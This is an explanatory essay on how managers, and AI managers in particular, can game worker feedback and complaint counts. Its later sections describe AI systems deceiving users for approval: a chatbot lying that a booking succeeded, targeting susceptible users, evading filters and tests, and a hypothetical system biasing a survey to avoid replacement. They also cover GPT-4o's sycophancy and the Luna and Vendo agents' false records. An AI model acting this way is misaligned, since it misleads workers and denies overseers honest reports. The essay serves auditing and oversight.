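The managers also had only a modest financial reason to cheat. The ratings made up 20% of their monthly performance score, and the rest came from production and other hard measures. Since bonuses were about a fifth of managers' pay, at most 4% of their monthly pay depended directly on the ratings, although the score also affected raises and promotions. Many managers apparently didn't notice the link between ratings and pay, since those in the rated teams were not significantly more likely than other managers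 to report that workers' feedback affected their earnings.

After six months the firm removed the ratings from the performance score, and after eight it stopped collecting them, but the improvements lasted. Cai and Wang also surveyed 69 workers who joined after the ratings had ended. Those who joined teams that had rated their managers reported more encouragement and empathy than those who joined other teams. Managers who had been charming workers only to raise their scores would have had no reason to continue.

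Learning explains these results better than incentives do. The manager in the numerical example knows what each hour of his time is worth, but the carmaker's managers apparently didn't. Their bonuses rose by 22.8% because their teams performed better, so they could have been earning more all along by treating workers well. J-PAL suggests that they may not have understood how much keeping workers mattered, or may not have known how to keep them. Feedback is valuable to such a manager, and he has less reason to corrupt it than one who already knows what his workers dislike and doesn't intend to change it.

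The trial doesn't contradict the accounts from Amazon, because it tested ratings that outsiders collected, with little money at stake, at a firm that had never asked workers to rate their managers. The firm later extended the system to nearly 20,000 workers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Whether the ratings stay honest there will depend on who collects them and on what managers have learned about influencing them. The original trial ran for only eight months, which is too short to show whether they will.

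### Which incentives an AI manager would share

An AI manager has no salary or promotion to gain from a high satisfaction score, but its owner can still make the score a target. The owner can do this directly, by instructing it to keep satisfaction above 85%, or indirectly, by renewing the supplier's contract only if workers seem happy. The supplier would also like a good figure for its advertising, and the executive who chose the system has a career to protect. These people may have more reason to inflate the score than the AI manager does, and they could do it by changing the system's instructions or the survey.

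An AI manager could also pressure workers with less effort. In the numerical example, a small bonus leads the human manager to fix the rotas because he has only ten hours, and any hour he spends coaching workers on the survey is lost to the rotas. Software can send a thousand personal messages about the survey without neglecting the rotas. If its only goal were a high score, it would do both, and even a tiny reward would make coaching worthwhile. Keeping the bonus small would no longer protect the survey, so the company would have to rely on private answers or a ban on such messages. A ban may be easier to enforce on software than on human managers, who can speak to workers privately, provided that the company keeps the software's messages and someone reads them.

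Workers' affection for their manager might matter less if the manager is an AI system, unless they wanted to protect a human supervisor who works under it and would share the blame. An AI manager also needn't fear embarrassment when its scores are posted on a noticeboard, or enjoy being popular, although training it on people's feedback could give it a similar tendency to seek approval.

Any system that controls shifts or overtime could still do workers favours to raise its scores, again at the owner's expense. An owner could remove much of the motive by keeping survey scores out of the system's targets and the supplier's contract. The system could still receive workers' specific complaints about rotas and penalties, which it would need to identify what to fix, as the carmaker's managers seem to have done.

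## Complaints handled by the system complained about

A board that doubts a satisfaction score of 89.0% might look at complaints instead. A complaint usually contains something an investigator can check, such as a date, a payslip or a list of shifts. But the worker normally has to give her name, because a company can't return missing pay to someone it can't identify. If the software that docked her pay also runs the grievance channel, it handles the complaint about its own decision.

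Suppose 200 of the hypothetical company's 1,000 workers have a problem worth complaining about in one month, such as missing pay or an unexplained penalty. The scheduling system runs the grievance channel, and its report to the board for that month shows 20 complaints.

### How 200 problems become 20 complaints

A worker can't complain until she finds the channel, and 80 of the 200 never do. Real channels can be just as obscure. Over a third of the Texas platform workers who told Human Rights Watch they had been deactivated couldn't work out how to appeal. A manager could hide a channel by moving it from the app's front page into a help menu, or by leaving common problems off the list of topics. Saved copies of the app's earlier screens would reveal the change, as would records of workers who searched the help pages and gave up.

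Of the 120 who find the channel, only 40 file a complaint, because giving in can be less trouble. In November 2020 the delivery company Shipt told Sandra C., a worker in Austin, that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Screenshots reviewed by Human Rights Watch showed one late delivery out of more than 60. She took the course because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing it, and reinstated her only after she had taken it twice more. She never appealed the original mistake, so a count of appeals would have missed it. A manager who wanted fewer complaints could demand extra documents or set short deadlines, though an auditor might notice how many workers started the form and didn't submit it.

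The system next labels 20 of the 40 messages as complaints and the other 20 as "questions" or "technical problems", which halves the complaint count without deleting any messages. An auditor could detect this by reading a random sample of the original messages, or by noticing that questions rose in the same week complaints fell.

How a company labels a worker's alleged misconduct can also determine whether the worker gets a hearing. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* explains that drivers there can't appeal a deactivation for fraud, harassment or assault, among other things. Uber's *Seattle deactivations policy* promises 14 days' notice except in cases of "egregious misconduct", which also includes fraud. There are good reasons to act quickly against a driver accused of assault, but the label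 may be wrong. Burcea's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* describes Steve McDougall, a Massachusetts courier whom Uber deactivated for "fraudulent activity" without further explanation. His income in a good week fell from $900 to $500. He won his appeal several months later. Under a rule like Washington's, he might have been unable to appeal because Uber had labelled his conduct as fraud.

### From the log to the board

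Somebody must now deal with the 20 logged complaints. Futurism reports that a deactivated Uber driver's first contact is an AI chatbot. The Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI*, based on a survey of 727 deactivated drivers across the United States, calls the appeals process broken. Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) promises that a person evaluates every appeal, never automated systems alone. Software could still select which evidence that person sees.

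The person reviewing an appeal also needs the power to change the decision. Human Rights Watch found that the call-centre staff who handle these disputes have little authority to do so. The company's records should show who decided each case, how long they spent on it and how often they changed the software's decision, because a reviewer who settles 60 appeals an hour and never changes a decision probably isn't examining the cases.

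An investigation can also be too superficial to find a mistake. *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* (Sadler, 2026) reports that the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, found that Uber had given the driver too little information about the allegations and hadn't investigated them properly. Uber has a reason to withhold details. A spokesperson told Work-Bites (*NYC App-Based Drivers*) that the company tries to let drivers respond without revealing which rider complained. But a driver can't easily rebut an accusation without knowing which trip it concerns. A proper investigation leaves requests for location data, recordings or witness accounts in the file, not just the accusation and the outcome.

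At the reply stage, a company can meet almost any deadline by sending a standard letter, unless somebody checks what the letter says. In the hypothetical company, the system corrects eight of the 20 problems and sends ten other workers the same paragraph saying that their feedback is valued. It closes all 18 cases within three days. The log would make it easy to find identical replies to very different complaints, and workers who complain again soon after the system closes their case.

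A company can also end a case by giving way before anyone rules on it. Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) concerns a driver whom Uber deactivated on 8 April 2025. He applied to the tribunal 16 days later. Uber then voluntarily reactivated him and argued that the tribunal could no longer order lost pay. The tribunal disagreed, because otherwise Uber could reactivate workers mid-case and "deny meaningful redress for unfair deactivation", according to TWU's *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory* (2025), a statement by the union that ran the case. Giving way early is usually good for the worker, who gets back to work sooner. But if the company records the case as "withdrawn", the board won't learn that the original decision was wrong, or that the same mistake may be affecting other people.

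The hypothetical system can now report that it received 20 complaints and resolved 90% of them within three days, which is accurate if "resolved" means closed. But it has corrected only eight of the 200 problems, or 4%.

### What a change in the count means

The number of complaints in the log is

logged complaints = problems × share filed × share logged as complaints

In the example, this is 200 × 20% × 50% = 20. A company with only 20 problems, all of them filed and logged, would report the same number. The board can't tell these companies apart from the count, and a change from one month to the next is just as ambiguous:

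| What happens next month | Problems | Share filed | Share logged | Logged complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 200 | 20% | 50% | 20 |
| Management improves | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| The form gets longer | 200 | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| More messages become "questions" | 200 | 20% | 25% | 10 |
| Management improves and workers trust the channel | 100 | 60% | 100% | 60 |

The best month for workers has the most complaints. A board that rewarded managers for a low count would equally reward improvement in one row and suppression in two others.

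Making complaints easier to file can also raise their number without any change in the workplace. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 applications in the ten months to April, almost as many as the 44,075 in the whole previous financial year. At that rate the year's total would be about 53,000, a fifth higher. Australian employers are unlikely to have become that much worse in a year. More people now bring cases without a lawyer, and early research for the tribunal suggests that a significant proportion use AI in their applications. Some of them presumably had good claims that they would once have dropped, and others have weak claims that a chatbot made sound strong, but we can't tell from the total how many there are of each.

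To learn which row of the table applies, the board needs to measure some problems independently of complaints. Underpayments, for example, leave a record whether or not anyone reports them. Suppose an auditor checks the payroll and finds 50 underpayments, only five of which led to a logged complaint, so about a tenth are reaching the log. If the number of complaints then halves while that share stays at a tenth, underpayments have probably become rarer. If the share has halved too, there are just as many underpayments and the log is missing more of them. The method works less well for bullying, which may leave no record. The share found for underpayments may not apply to bullying either, because workers may be more willing to report missing money than a supervisor's insults.

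### Reversal rates and waiting times

Deactivation appeals are among the best-documented complaints by gig workers, perhaps because people who have already lost their accounts have less to fear from complaining, but the published figures can be very inconsistent. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a dispute in New York. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which campaigns for stronger protection for drivers, collected nearly 350 questionnaires from deactivated drivers, and a civil rights organisation analysed them. Of 154 Uber drivers who had appealed, 95% were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, a workers' organisation partly funded by Uber, replied that it had got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in the previous year, or 90% of the cases it opened.

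Selection can explain some of the gap, because a survey of deactivated drivers will tend to miss people who have got their accounts back and no longer think of themselves as deactivated. But if 90% of appeals succeeded, drivers who lost would have to be 171 times as likely to end up in the survey as drivers who won. That would be hard to believe of a general survey of people who had appealed, but more plausible if the alliance mostly heard from drivers who still needed help.

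The guild's figure has a selective denominator too. It leaves out drivers who never opened a case, and the review panel that the guild developed with Uber excludes those accused of crimes such as theft or assault. Some of the successful cases may also have been easy to resolve. Uber says that most account access problems are temporary and often involve issues such as expired documents. A driver who uploads a new insurance certificate and returns to work the next day may count as a reinstatement, but her case is weak evidence of how the company treats someone who disputes an accusation.

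Uber told Khafagy that it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025. That figure presumably leaves out drivers whom Uber locked out for three months and then reinstated. It would be more useful to follow every driver who lost access in a given month, including those who never appealed, until they returned or gave up.

*Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) suggests that outside help matters. It examined cases in Seattle under a city programme that gave drivers representation. About 80% of those who received help got their accounts back, according to The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*. Drivers had to qualify for representation, however, so this high success rate may leave out those with hopeless cases. Burcea reports that over half of all the deactivations were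 for minor matters, such as submitting a scan of a document instead of the original.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the accusation was false. *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints* (McNamara, 2026) describes an Australian driver who had attracted over 15 complaints about safety and conduct, but won his case because Uber hadn't followed the official code for deactivations. Umair Ayyub's removal looks more like a wrong decision. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that an algorithm removed the Canberra courier even though he had met an 85% performance target after his final warning. In April 2026 the tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate him. If a company records both cases only as "reversed", its records won't show whether its procedure or its algorithm needs fixing.

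Waiting times are also hard to interpret. Burcea reports an Uber spokesperson's claim that the company resolves 99% of appeals within three days, but also that McDougall waited several months. Keegan Lee, a DoorDash courier who failed a facial recognition check, waited three months. In a Fair Work Commission case, Uber reactivated a driver 67 days after deactivating him over a background check in December 2025. Among the Seattle drivers who eventually returned, the median suspension was 111 days. People whose appeals go smoothly rarely end up in a tribunal or a newspaper, so these cases are probably much slower than average.

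A company can resolve 99% of appeals within three days and still keep people waiting for months. Suppose a driver loses access to work and appeals ten times over four months. The company rejects the first nine appeals and accepts the tenth, each within three days. It has resolved every appeal on time, but the driver has lost four months' income. Measuring from the day she lost access to the day she returned would capture the full delay.

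### What a worker risks by complaining

A formal complaint exposes a worker more than a survey answer does, because she usually has to give her name. There is little evidence that platforms punish people for complaining, but even a small risk of punishment can deter workers.

Suppose a courier earning $500 a week is missing $50 and thinks she has an 80% chance of getting it back if she complains. The complaint is worth $40 to her on average. A deactivation lasting 67 days, like the Australian driver's, would cost her about $4,800. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that complaining will lead to one, her expected loss is $48, and she is better off not complaining. If she were missing $400, the complaint would be worth $320, and she would be better off making it even if she thought the risk was 5%.

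Frightened workers therefore stop making small complaints before they stop making large ones. If a company's log shows fewer but more serious complaints, workers may have become more afraid, or the company may have fixed its minor problems. The payroll check can help distinguish these explanations by showing whether small underpayments are still happening.

Workers would have less to fear if a platform needed a good reason to deactivate them, or at least had to warn them first. New York City passed a law against deactivating drivers without notice, but Uber and Lyft have blocked it, according to *Ride-hailing platforms block NYC's new driver deactivation protections* (Stephens, 2026).

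### Complaints that an AI system sorts and summarises

A person can read 20 complaints a month in full, but a company that receives 20,000 will be tempted to have a language model sort them and write a summary for the board.

A summary can mislead without containing anything false. Imagine a worker who writes, "I reported the broken loading ramp on Monday, and since then the system has given me no weekend shifts." A model might summarise this as a report of faulty equipment and a request for weekend work. Both parts are fair, but the summary omits the suggestion of retaliation. Grouping complaints by theme can also mislead. If 12 complaints are about split shifts, seven are about pay and one is about a locked fire exit, a summary of the main themes will leave out the fire exit.

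Fixed categories also lose information. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems in their jobs, including bank staff who had to explain loan decisions made by software to customers. Two bankers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. The bankers thought the software had missed this context, and it gave them few ways to add it. A complaints system could fail in the same way if it recorded that a courier was late but had nowhere to record that the warehouse had given her the parcels an hour late.

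Human clerks also soften complaints and leave things out, but a careless clerk affects only the cases she handles. When a single model processes every complaint in the company, its biases affect all of them, probably in the same direction. This would be particularly worrying if the model played down complaints about automated management.

However, a model is easier to test than a clerk. An auditor could have it summarize several hundred complaints twice, with "the scheduling system" blamed in one version and "my supervisor" in the other, and compare how serious the problem sounds in the two sets of summaries. The auditor should also compare summaries with the original messages. If the model drops the main allegation from one complaint in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of those complaints. These checks take little effort, but the company must keep the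 originals where the system can't edit them.

### Fewer chances to tell a person

Many problems never become formal complaints because a worker mentions them to a supervisor, who fixes them. Software that takes over the supervisor's job may remove these conversations. Lee and colleagues found signs of this among five of their interviewees, whose systems scheduled staff, allocated resources or made recommendations that were hard to refuse. A crew member at a chain said, "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers". Another described the system as a new manager and said a person now came in once a week to check that the crew was following it. Lee and colleagues conclude that workers had fewer reasons and opportunities to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn from each other.

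The loss matters most for problems that no single decision reveals. One crew member wondered why the system always seemed to put the same colleague at the bar, and whether speed was really the reason. Each assignment might look reasonable on its own, so this complaint doesn't fit a form with fields for the date and time of an incident. Workers are more likely to notice such a pattern when they talk to each other, and a human manager who hears the same complaint from four people may notice it too.

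Only two of the five were crew members, and the interviews were about daily work with AI, not grievances in particular, so the study can't show how often problems go unreported as a result. Other workers at least expect something similar. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 23 managers and workers to imagine workplaces where AI copies of managers attended meetings and passed information between levels of the organisation. Participants saw uses for the copies but worried about losing informal contact.

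If these conversations disappear, the complaint count becomes even harder to interpret. Some problems that a supervisor would have fixed quietly will become formal complaints and raise the count, while others will go unreported.

### The case for automated handling

The most obvious advantage of automated complaint handling is speed. A courier who has a problem with an order at midnight needs an answer in minutes, and chat support served the Indian gig workers well in that situation. Software can also apply the same rule to everyone, whereas tired call-centre workers may decide identical cases differently. It could also reply in the worker's own language. Some people may find it easier to tell a machine than a stranger that a supervisor has harassed them, or that they didn't understand a form, though this probably depends on who they think will read the conversation.

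Complaints handled by humans may not get a fair hearing either. Khafagy reports that Ousmane Diallo, a New York driver, said at a public hearing in 2025 that he had contacted the companies many times without success since they deactivated him in 2018.

The risk of bias depends heavily on who runs the software. The Fair Work Commission is considering an AI voice agent that would answer helpline calls first, to cut waiting times and redirect people who need a different organisation. The agent might make mistakes, but the tribunal isn't the employer that callers are complaining about, so it has less reason to turn them away. A scheduling system is in a much worse position to judge complaints about its own rotas.

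A company could keep most of the speed by letting the software grant complaints but not refuse them. In the hypothetical company, the system would still correct eight of the 20 problems immediately, perhaps with a cap of $100 each to limit false claims. The other 12 would go to someone outside the scheduling team who has the power to overrule the system. This would cost more than sending standard replies, and it would not help with the 180 problems that were never logged.

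## Whether an AI system would learn to game worker feedback

An AI manager has no bonus to earn, so it would need another reason to game worker feedback. Its developer may have trained it on workers' feedback. Its owner may have told it to keep the scores workers give it above a threshold. Or it may have a different goal that it could no longer pursue if bad feedback led the owner to correct or replace it.

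### How influencing the answers could pay

A causal diagram shows what these three situations have in common. It has five boxes in a row, connected in order by arrows: the system's decisions, the quality of the jobs, the workers' opinions, their recorded answers, and the system's objective. Along this path, better decisions lead to better jobs, happier workers and better answers. Two more arrows start at the system's decisions. One goes straight to the workers' opinions and represents persuasion. The other goes straight to the recorded answers and represents things like choosing whom to ask or frightening people into ticking "satisfied".

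All these paths end in the same box, so a system that optimises only for that box will use whichever path is easiest. Theorists call the shortcuts feedback tampering. The incentive to use them comes from the layout of the diagram, so any sufficiently capable optimiser would have it, whether or not anyone designed it to deceive. The owner can remove this incentive by cutting the shortcuts, for example by having someone else run the survey, or by making sure the answers don't affect anything the system is optimising for.

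If a developer trains the system on worker feedback, the system can learn to influence that feedback without planning anything. Suppose an AI manager answers workers' questions about their rotas, and the workers give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Honest replies get a thumbs up 60% of the time. Misleading replies, which hide bad news, get one 75% of the time, but at first they make up only 1% of replies. If each round of training makes a type of reply more common in proportion to its approval rate, the odds of a misleading reply grow by a quarter per round. They start at 1 to 99, and after 21 rounds more than half of the replies are misleading.

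A system that has to meet a target doesn't need this training, but it has to work out how to raise the score. Suppose the owner tells it to keep satisfaction at or above 85% when 600 of the hypothetical company's 1,000 workers are satisfied. It could improve the jobs until another 250 are satisfied, which might require higher pay. Or it could leave 295 of the 400 dissatisfied workers off the survey list, since 600 ÷ 705 is 85.1%. One advantage of a threshold over a reward for every extra point is that the system has little reason to influence workers if 90% of them are already satisfied.

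In the remaining case, the score itself is not part of the system's goal. Suppose its only goal is to cut labour costs. Split shifts save $10,000 a month, and the best alternative saves $4,000. If the board learns what workers think, it will ban split shifts. If the board catches the system biasing the survey, it will replace the system, which then saves nothing. Over a year, the system would save $48,000 with an honest survey. With a biased one, it would save $120,000 if nobody noticed and nothing if it were caught, so biasing the survey gives higher expected savings as long as the chance of getting caught is below 60%. To do this, the system would have to understand how the board uses the survey and plan months ahead.

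### An experiment with simulated users

Good experimental evidence supports the training explanation, though it doesn't come from a workplace. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

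One of their four settings resembles a problem that an AI manager could easily have. A user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot lied that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or it kept asking for details as though nothing had failed.

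Suppose a worker asks an AI manager about $50 of missing pay, and the payroll software rejects the correction. "I've fixed it" will probably get a better rating than "I couldn't fix it", at least until payday. If the developer trains the system only on ratings from the end of each chat, the training will reward the lie. Ratings collected after payday would be much harder to game.

The other three settings were further from ordinary management:

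- Users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved when it supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. (The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic.)
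- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme they were.

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and preliminary tests with another training method gave similar results. The problem therefore seems to come more from the feedback than from any particular model or method.

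In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for the failed booking, because nobody can see the error, but real people would differ in how they respond to a therapist who encourages drug use. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The background information implied that some were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to treat everybody else properly. It also learned to do this when the background information didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

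A small calculation shows why training favours this kind of targeting. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 workers are susceptible to manipulation. An honest reply gets a thumbs up from 60% of all workers, and a manipulative one gets a thumbs up from 90% of the susceptible workers but only 40% of the others. Then:

| Policy | Thumbs up from 1,000 workers |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 600 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 410 |
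| Manipulative with the 20 only | 606 |

Training will favour the last policy if the system can tell who the 20 are. An employer's records would give it plenty of clues, such as who has never refused a shift or who always asks for an advance on their wages. Approval would rise from 60.0% to 60.6%, which the board would hardly notice.

### Why safeguards and tests missed the problem

Williams and colleagues found that mixing standard safety examples into each training round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

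Another language model then acted as a filter, discarding conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly, whatever rating the user gave. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In some settings, the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from borderline cases that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot. Something similar could happen if a company filtered out false claims that a worker's pay had been fixed, and its system learned to persuade workers that $50 wasn't worth pursuing.

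Standard tests also often missed the harm. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users had been susceptible, there was no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores without reducing the harm in the therapy setting, so a buyer comparing scores might have preferred a chatbot that was just as harmful.

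An auditor who tests an AI manager by posing as typical workers may miss misbehaviour that affects only a susceptible few. Real conversations are a better source, but the auditor needs a large random sample. If 2% of workers are susceptible, a sample of 30 workers has only a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. The auditor would still have to recognise the manipulation, and a language model that judged the conversations in the experiment often failed to recognise the subtler kinds.

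Asking the system to explain itself may not help much either. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before each reply, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An AI manager might similarly explain that it left exhausted workers out of a survey to spare them the effort, even though leaving them out could bias the results.

The experiment has clear limits. The researchers picked settings in which they expected trouble, and their simulated users couldn't keep payslips, compare notes with colleagues or learn from experience that the chatbot lies. Most of the training used only one or two exchanges per conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot didn't become noticeably more harmful. We can therefore infer little about whether a system would learn to manage workers' opinions over months.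 The models were also far less capable than those available in 2026, and newer ones could be better at manipulating people, at recognising that they shouldn't, or both.

### Feedback from real people

A milder version of the problem has occurred in a product with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become far too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

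OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. User approval was a poor check on a system that had partly learned to win approval. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the change in behavior came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Excessive agreeableness is also less serious than lying about a booking.

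Williams and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Wen and others in which real people judged language models' answers. Training on human ratings taught the models to convince people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. The models had no information about individual raters, so they could learn only tricks that worked on people in general. An AI manager would have records of each worker's hours, earnings and past complaints, which should make it easier to learn how to influence that worker's feedback.

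### What an AI manager has done in practice

The best-documented AI manager of human workers is Luna, a system built on Anthropic's Claude models that runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. As an experiment, the startup Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop opened on 1 April 2026. Luna chose the stock, advertised the jobs and conducted about 20 interviews of five to 15 minutes each, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

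Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna explained that saying so in a job advert would confuse people and "likely deter good applicants". This is the closest Luna has come to gaming feedback, because it left out a fact to get a better response from people. But the applicants weren't judging Luna as their manager, and human recruiters also leave unattractive facts out of adverts.

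Luna has also made false claims, telling a reporter that the shop sold tea and saying it had signed the lease, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which relays reporting by NBC News. An OECD incident database entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, calls such statements lies, but an AI wrote the summary and the OECD doesn't present it as its official view. Confusion is at least as good an explanation, because Luna had little to gain from inventing tea and used a cheaper, more error-prone model for speech.

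A confused system can produce the same false record as one that has learned to lie. Andon Labs ran another system, Vendo, in a live test with about 25 journalists who were ordering supplies for a conference. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo, overwhelmed by requests, noted that it had procured items when it hadn't, then ordered everything the night before. Those notes would have misled a customer who read them, much as the simulated users were misled about their failed bookings, but nothing suggests that Vendo wrote them to get better feedback.

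Luna also watches its staff. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna updated the staff handbook after security footage showed an employee checking a phone during a slow hour. The magazine also reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it had hired. A satisfaction survey might easily miss this gap, since a woman who didn't know her colleague's wage would have no reason to complain about it.

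#### The dismissal and the late opening

Andon Labs announced in August 2026 that Luna, an AI store manager, had decided to dismiss an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but Luna had lost track of it, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna recommended parting ways only after the lab told it to search its memory for the rules and think about whether the employee was the right fit. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought it looked as though the humans had led Luna to the decision.

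The Star says Luna routinely forgave the lateness, whereas The Next Web says it issued warnings and arranged extra training for months. Either way, Luna had no known ratings to gain by being lenient, so an auditor who finds a lenient AI manager with a high score shouldn't assume it was lenient to get the score.

A smaller incident in July is the most relevant to worker feedback. An employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway. An owner who relied on that record would have thought the shop opened on time. The error favoured the worker, but such a system could also record an unsafe loading ramp as "no issue".

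#### Why the shop can't settle the question

No published account shows Luna manipulating what its workers say about it, but it also had little reason to. It was instructed to make a profit. Consistent with that, it told Sherwood News, a financial news site, that its success is measured by profitability and brand growth, though this is only Luna's own description. The accounts mention no staff survey that could have affected its training or led to its replacement.

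The staff also had less to fear than most gig workers. Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay, and another system alerts the lab when Luna breaks its rules. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, one employee said it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes much harsher descriptions of working under an AI manager, though they may not come from the same shop. A satisfaction rate would mean little anyway with only two or three employees at a time.

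At another Andon Labs business, a Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona, the staff found their own way to give feedback. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and the baristas eventually displayed its odd purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in Willison (2026). People who feared their manager probably wouldn't do this. The shelf also shows how workers can get around a manager's records, because Mona couldn't relabel a public display as a technical question.

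These experiments suggest that the more elaborate kinds of gaming were beyond Luna in 2026. Luna forgot its own attendance policy, so it was unlikely to keep up a year-long plan to stop a board from finding out about split shifts. But a model that had learned in training to game feedback wouldn't need to remember a plan, because it would give misleading replies out of habit.

### How language models weigh workers' enjoyment

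An AI manager might have less reason to game feedback if it gave some weight to workers' enjoyment for its own sake, because it would then sometimes improve jobs even when this didn't raise its score. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight 21 language models give to workers' enjoyment. Each model played a manager assigning projects to either a human or an AI. The researchers told it how accurately each would do the work and how much the human would enjoy it compared with another available task. They also gave similar choices to 800 people.

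In the first experiment, which didn't say how important the projects were, people gave up one point of accuracy for about 3.5 points of enjoyment, on a scale where enjoyment could reach 100. If the human was ten points more accurate than the AI but would dislike the project by more than about 35 points, people tended to give the project to the AI. Most of the language models made such trade-offs too. Eight of the 21 gave enjoyment significantly less weight than people did, some only about a seventh as much, and five gave it significantly more.

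The models gave much less weight to workers' enjoyment when a project was important. People required about six points of enjoyment to give up one point of accuracy on important projects, compared with three on unimportant ones. Most models shifted much further than people did. On important projects, 11 of the 21 models behaved as though a point of accuracy was worth more than 20 points of enjoyment, and five never let enjoyment override accuracy. If an employer told such a system that every delivery was critical, the system might stop considering whether workers liked their jobs.

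These choices were hypothetical and involved no feedback channel. The models received the worker's enjoyment as a number, whereas an AI manager would have to learn it from what she says. Suppose she would dislike a task by 40 points but cautiously reports only 10, and she is ten points more accurate than the AI. If she had told the truth, a manager that weighs enjoyment as people do would have spared her the task, because 40 exceeds the 35 points needed to outweigh her advantage in accuracy. Because she reports only 10, it gives her the task. A well-meaning AI manager can therefore treat workers badly because they are afraid of it, so it needs honest answers to meet its own aims.

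### Objections and the unintended version

A company can avoid the training problem by not training the system on worker feedback, and most employers who buy an AI system presumably won't retrain it themselves. This removes the best-documented cause of feedback gaming, though perhaps not all of its effects. Developers may already have trained the system on other people's approval, and Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits often carried over from one of their settings to another. An owner can still set a satisfaction target or replace systems that get bad feedback.

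Companies can select for biased surveys even without training a model. Suppose a supplier compares two rules for sending out a satisfaction question, one that sends it at random times and one that sends it just after a good shift. With the shift figures used earlier, random timing gives a score of 60% and the other rule gives 80%. In a routine product test, the supplier would pick the second rule, and the staff who ran the test might sincerely believe they had found a better time to reach people. This can happen without advanced AI or any intent to deceive, so it is probably a more immediate risk than an AI manager that schemes against its owner.

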